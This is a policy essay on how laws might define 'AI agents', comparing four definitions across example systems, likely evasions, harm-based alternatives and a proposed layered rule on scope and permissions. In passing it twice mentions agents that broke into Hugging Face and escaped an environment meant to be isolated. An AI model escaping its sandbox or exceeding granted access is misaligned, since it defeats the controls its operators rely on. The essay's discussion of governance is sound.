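- Full autonomy: an AI agent is software that carries out a whole task with no human supervision.
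- Functional: an AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its next action while the task is running and then carrying it out.
- Decision-based: an AI agent is software whose actions take effect without a person having decided on each one.
- Capability-based: an AI agent is any software that could work out and carry out the steps towards a goal if somebody connected it to ordinary tools.

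Some details of the systems affect the answers. The programmer who has given the coding agent blanket approval still watches it. The scheduled script copies a company's files to a backup disk at three in the morning, when nobody is there. A trader watches the trading program, which buys and sells shares by fixed rules. The team of three agents pays a company's bills overnight. One reads each invoice, another checks it against the order, and the third sends the money.

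| System | Full autonomy | Functional | Decision-based | Capability-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that only answers | No | No | No | Yes |
| Coding agent, approved step by step | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same agent, blanket approval | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scheduled script | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rule-based trading program | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Open-weight model released without tools | No | No | No | Yes |
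| Hiring score read by a manager | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Team of agents | Only as a team | Only as a team | Yes | Yes |

The four definitions come close to agreeing only about the team, and even there two of them depend on treating three programs as one.

The full-autonomy definition does worst, because it covers a backup script but neither version of the coding agent. A stricter version, like those China and Britain once used for weapons, would cover nothing in the table. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel got similar results for real products. On a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, none of the four systems they graded reached 5, and even a Waymo driverless taxi got only 4. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, got the same 3 as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, although AlphaGo can only place stones on a board and Claude could operate a computer. The two differed on a separate scale for efficacy,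 where AlphaGo got 1 and Claude got 3.

Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, found a similar pattern in definitions of AI generally. AI researchers preferred definitions based on what a system does, which cover technology already in use, while policy-makers preferred definitions that compare systems with human thinking, which mostly fit hypothetical future machines.

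The functional definition gives the most sensible results for coding agents. It is weakest on the trading program, which chooses each trade by rules that its author fixed in advance. Whether such a program "selects" its trades is the same question as the old dispute over whether the Phalanx "selects" its targets. A drafter could settle it by requiring an AI model to make the choice.

Extra wording can easily spoil a functional definition. In *Mind The Gap*, Marcel Osmond and Thomas Jego propose one assembled from six AI developers' documentation. It requires "minimal human intervention", which probably excludes the coding agent when a person approves each step. It also describes an agent as "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". On a literal reading, the agents that broke into Hugging Face stopped being agents when they escaped. The definition probably has this problem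 because developers' documentation describes how a product should behave. Osmond and Jego do better in their main argument, where they hold that a system becomes an agent when software runs a model in a loop and gives it tools, however many models take part.

Under the decision-based definition, a coding agent is autonomous in one of its two settings but not the other, and the hiring score can't be clearly classified until somebody finds out how the manager uses it. The capability-based definition covers every modern chatbot.

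### Changing one fact at a time

A company that wants to avoid a law will look for the cheapest change that takes its product outside the definition. A US Senate bill on humanoid robots made in certain countries defines a humanoid partly by its body shape. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) warns that loose definitions like this one can exempt a robot with the same vulnerabilities because it moves on wheels instead of legs.

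Suppose a company sells a single agent that reads invoices, checks them and pays them overnight with nobody watching. All four definitions cover it. The company or its customer then makes one of four changes.

| Change | Full autonomy | Functional | Decision-based | Capability-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee clicks "approve all" each evening, unread | No | Yes | Not on a literal reading | Yes |
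| One company's software chooses the payments, another's makes them | Neither product | Neither product | Only the one that pays | Only the one that chooses |
| The company calls it an "assistant" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company sells the bank connection separately | Not until the customer connects it | Not until the customer connects it | Not until the customer connects it | Yes |

Adding an approval click is the easiest change, and it takes a system outside two of the definitions. A court might look past the click to what actually determined the outcome, as Europe's highest court did with the bank's decision in the SCHUFA case, but somebody would have to sue first.

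Splitting the product between two companies, so that one company's software chooses the payments and the other's makes them, changes the result under every definition. The functional definition no longer covers either company's software, because it requires the same software to choose actions and carry them out. The decision-based definition still covers the software that makes the payments, although the company that sells it had no part in choosing them. The capability-based definition applies to the company that made the choices, which seems the right place for most duties, but only because it covers anything built on a capable model.

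The new name makes no difference, because none of the four definitions depends on what a company calls its product. It would matter under a definition that used the words "designed to" or relied on advertising. Courts have some practice in ignoring such labels. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's website chatbot misled a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline tried to treat the chatbot as a separate "agent" responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable.

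Selling the bank connection separately moves the duties to the customer under three of the definitions. That is reasonable if the customer really chose the tool, but much less so if the customer bought it on instructions in the seller's installation guide.

### The case for regulating harms without defining agents

Some scholars would avoid these problems by not defining agents at all. Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, point out that lawmakers' definitions have already affected things they weren't meant to cover, and that technical progress keeps making robots harder to define. For cars, they propose "rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior" (quoted in Schuett) instead of rules that depend on whether a car is a robot. A car that runs a red light is equally dangerous whether a person or a machine is driving.

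The trading program in the table supports them. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital, an American broker, more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The securities regulator fined the firm under a rule on brokers' risk controls, and nobody had to decide whether the software was an agent.

A good deal of existing law works this way:

- A California law passed in 2025 prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI acted autonomously, according to Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026).
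- The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective AI systems from December 2026, without proof of fault, as a summary of *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes.
- Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

Having a manager read the score does little to protect an employer in Illinois, because the ban applies to discrimination regardless of how much weight the manager gave the software. Dividing the work between companies may not help either. In an age discrimination case, a federal court accepted that Workday, which sells hiring software, could be liable as an "agent" of the employers using it, in the ordinary legal sense of someone who acts for another. *Pramana* (2026) mentions that the court also let the applicants proceed as a nationwide group.

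Herbosch (2025) argues that today's agents resemble ordinary products more than people assume, so liability law needs only small changes. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect and thinks courts can borrow from medical malpractice cases when the cause of an injury is hard to prove. Desai and Riedl (2026) think software engineering already constrains agents, in some ways more strongly than the law constrains a human agent. For example, a bank's server can refuse any payment above a limit, whatever the agent requests.

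These are good arguments against a general statute on agents, but they are weaker when a legislature wants to prevent harm instead of compensating for it. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of keeping human agents honest (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Compensation requires proof of what happened, and the logs may not exist unless a law required somebody to keep them. It also requires a defendant who can pay, and a two-person firm can't cover a hospital's losses. Under the EU directive, a company gets no compensation for a deleted business database, which is among the most likely kinds of damage. An engineering control, such as the limit on the bank's server, protects people only if somebody has set it, and it can fail, as it did when the agents that reached Hugging Face got out of an environment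 that was supposed to be isolated.

Harm-based rules need definitions as well, so a legislature that stops defining agents may end up arguing about how to define harm. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the whole duty depends on what that term means. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared code for the programming language Ruby. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

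*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the same institute, recommends deciding which harm a law addresses before deciding whom to regulate. If courts can deal with the harm afterwards, as they usually can with a misleading chatbot, the law doesn't need to define agents. If the harm would be too fast or too large for that, the law has to require precautions beforehand and specify who must take them. Harm-based law should probably apply to everyone, with a definition of agents used only for a few preventive duties.

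### A layered definition

A law could use part of each definition where that part works best. It would have four rules.

- Scope. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions towards a goal while a task is running, and software carries them out. Programs that one operator runs together on a task count as one agent, and so do parts that a seller markets for use together. The developer must provide logs and a way to stop the agent, and the operator must be identifiable.
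- Permissions. Whoever lets an agent spend money, send or delete other people's data, or change a live system must set limits that match the damage it could do.
- Decisions about people. Anyone who uses software to score, rank or decide about people in listed fields, such as hiring and lending, has duties towards those people. The duties are lighter for those who can show real human review.
- Capability. The developer of a model that can do serious damage with ordinary tools, such as breaking into protected computers, must secure it and reduce the risks before releasing it. The regulator judges this from several tests and uses training compute only to decide which models need them.

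Only the rules on scope and permissions use the term "AI agent". Hiring software and open model weights need rules of their own, but calling them agents would not improve those rules. The scope can be broad because falling within it imposes little burden, which is also what made the two-tier approach acceptable in Geneva.

The permissions rule matters most in classifying these systems. Schuett compares two virtual assistants, one that reminds its owner of friends' birthdays and one that can buy things. Both may run on the same model, but only the second can cost its owner a lot of money.

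Several published proposals use permissions in a similar way. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says "I Agree," Who's Consenting?* suggests levels of delegation with tighter limits at each. An agent that books, pays and forwards the invoice by itself would need a budget, a list of permitted actions and an off switch. Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" that shows other parties and their software how much authority an agent has. With such a signal, the Air Canada chatbot could have indicated that it could sell tickets but not grant discounts. Hacker and Holweg would also bar agents from concluding certain contracts, such as those worth more than about €1 million.

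*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a registration scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. A fuller version would record the agent's function, responsible company, data access and degree of autonomy, and would offer the company legal protections in return. Registration would suit agents with broad permissions, but registering every coding assistant would produce millions of entries that nobody would read.

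The US Senate's AI AGENT Act makes the mistake of building permissions into a definition. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, defines a "custodial user agent" as one that a user has expressly authorised in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". This excludes an agent with vague, undocumented authority, although such an agent is more dangerous. The flaw may do little harm in this bill, which seems designed partly to give custodial user agents access to large online platforms, so companies would want to qualify. In a safety law, the same definition would reward carelessness by exempting agents whose authority was poorly specified. Limits on authority belong among the duties a law imposes, and the bill has some good ones. According to the summary by the Office of Senator Mark Warner, an agent must keep records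 of its actions in real time and may not pass on its authority without the user's specific consent.

### The eight systems again

| System | Result under the layered law |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that only answers | Not an agent. Its model needs testing if it is powerful enough |
| Coding agent, approved step by step | An agent. The developer provides logs and an off switch, and the programmer has almost no duties |
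| Same agent, blanket approval | An agent. The programmer, or the employer, must also limit what it can delete or send |
| Scheduled script | No duties |
| Rule-based trading program | Not an agent. Financial rules still apply |
| Open-weight model released without tools | Not an agent. The developer has duties before release if tests show it can do serious damage |
| Hiring score read by a manager | Not an agent. The employer has duties towards applicants |
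| Team of agents | One agent. The company that runs it must limit the payments |

The evasions work less well against this version. If someone clicks "approve" without reading, the duties still apply, because they depend on what the agent can pay and not on who approved the payment. Renaming the agent still has no effect. If two companies market their halves of the invoice agent for use together, the law treats the halves as one product. Otherwise, the customer who combined them has to set the limits, because the customer chose the permissions. The same applies if the customer bought the bank connection separately.

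The law still has a gap where nobody clearly combined the parts of a system. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that an agent can find other agents and start working with them during a task, so no one can fix the system's boundary when designing it. A company's invoice agent, for example, might hand a disputed bill to a negotiating agent it found online. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent that copies itself should generally give the copies only some of its permissions. A law could extend this to outside agents and hold the company responsible for any authority its agent passes on. The company would then have good reason to limit how much authority its agent passes on, but it would still have trouble finding out what the other agent did.

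### What the layers would cost

The most obvious drawback is complexity. If the invoice agent's owner also used it to rank job applicants, one product would fall under three of the rules, and the company that made the model might fall under the fourth. Hacker and Holweg make a similar objection to adding a category for general-purpose agents to the AI Act. The Act already has several layers of duties, and another would most burden the small firms that build agents on other companies' models. They see "no major urgency" for reform, partly because EU cybersecurity and liability laws already cover many of the risks.

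But Hacker and Holweg also describe cases that the AI Act handles badly. A coding agent that installs security updates on people's computers fits none of the high-risk categories. An agent built on a small, efficient model may also fall outside the rules for general-purpose models, which start at about 10^23 training operations under the Commission's guidelines, even if its tools make it as risky as an agent built on a larger model. A permissions rule would cover both agents. The EU could add that rule without changing the rest of the Act, which would be much simpler than adopting all four layers.

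Small developers would face more uncertainty than large ones. A bank's compliance department could easily apply a rule that limits must "match the damage" an agent could do, but two people who have just connected an agent to their customers' accounts would find it hard. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when changes to an agent turn it into a different agent, and suggest reassessing agents regularly in each context where people use them. To spare small firms that work, the regulator could publish settings that always count as sufficient, such as a spending cap of €500 a day with restorable backups of anything the agent can delete. A firm could check these settings in ten minutes, though they would be too strict for some firms and too loose for others.

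The system would also depend on the regulators' skill. New York City's inspectors missed most of the potential violations of its hiring law that state auditors found, although checking whether an employer has published an audit is fairly simple. It is much harder to judge whether a manager really reviewed a score, or whether a model could break into a power company.

Casey and Lemley advise that any definitions the law can't avoid should be short-lived and written by regulators instead of legislators. This makes sense for spending caps and capability tests, but it gives still more work to the same officials. A legislature could reduce the risk by introducing the rules in stages. Scope and permissions could come first, because an inspector can check them from an agent's settings and logs. The capability rule could wait until the regulator had hired people who could run the tests, although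 until then this law would impose no specific duties for the most dangerous models.
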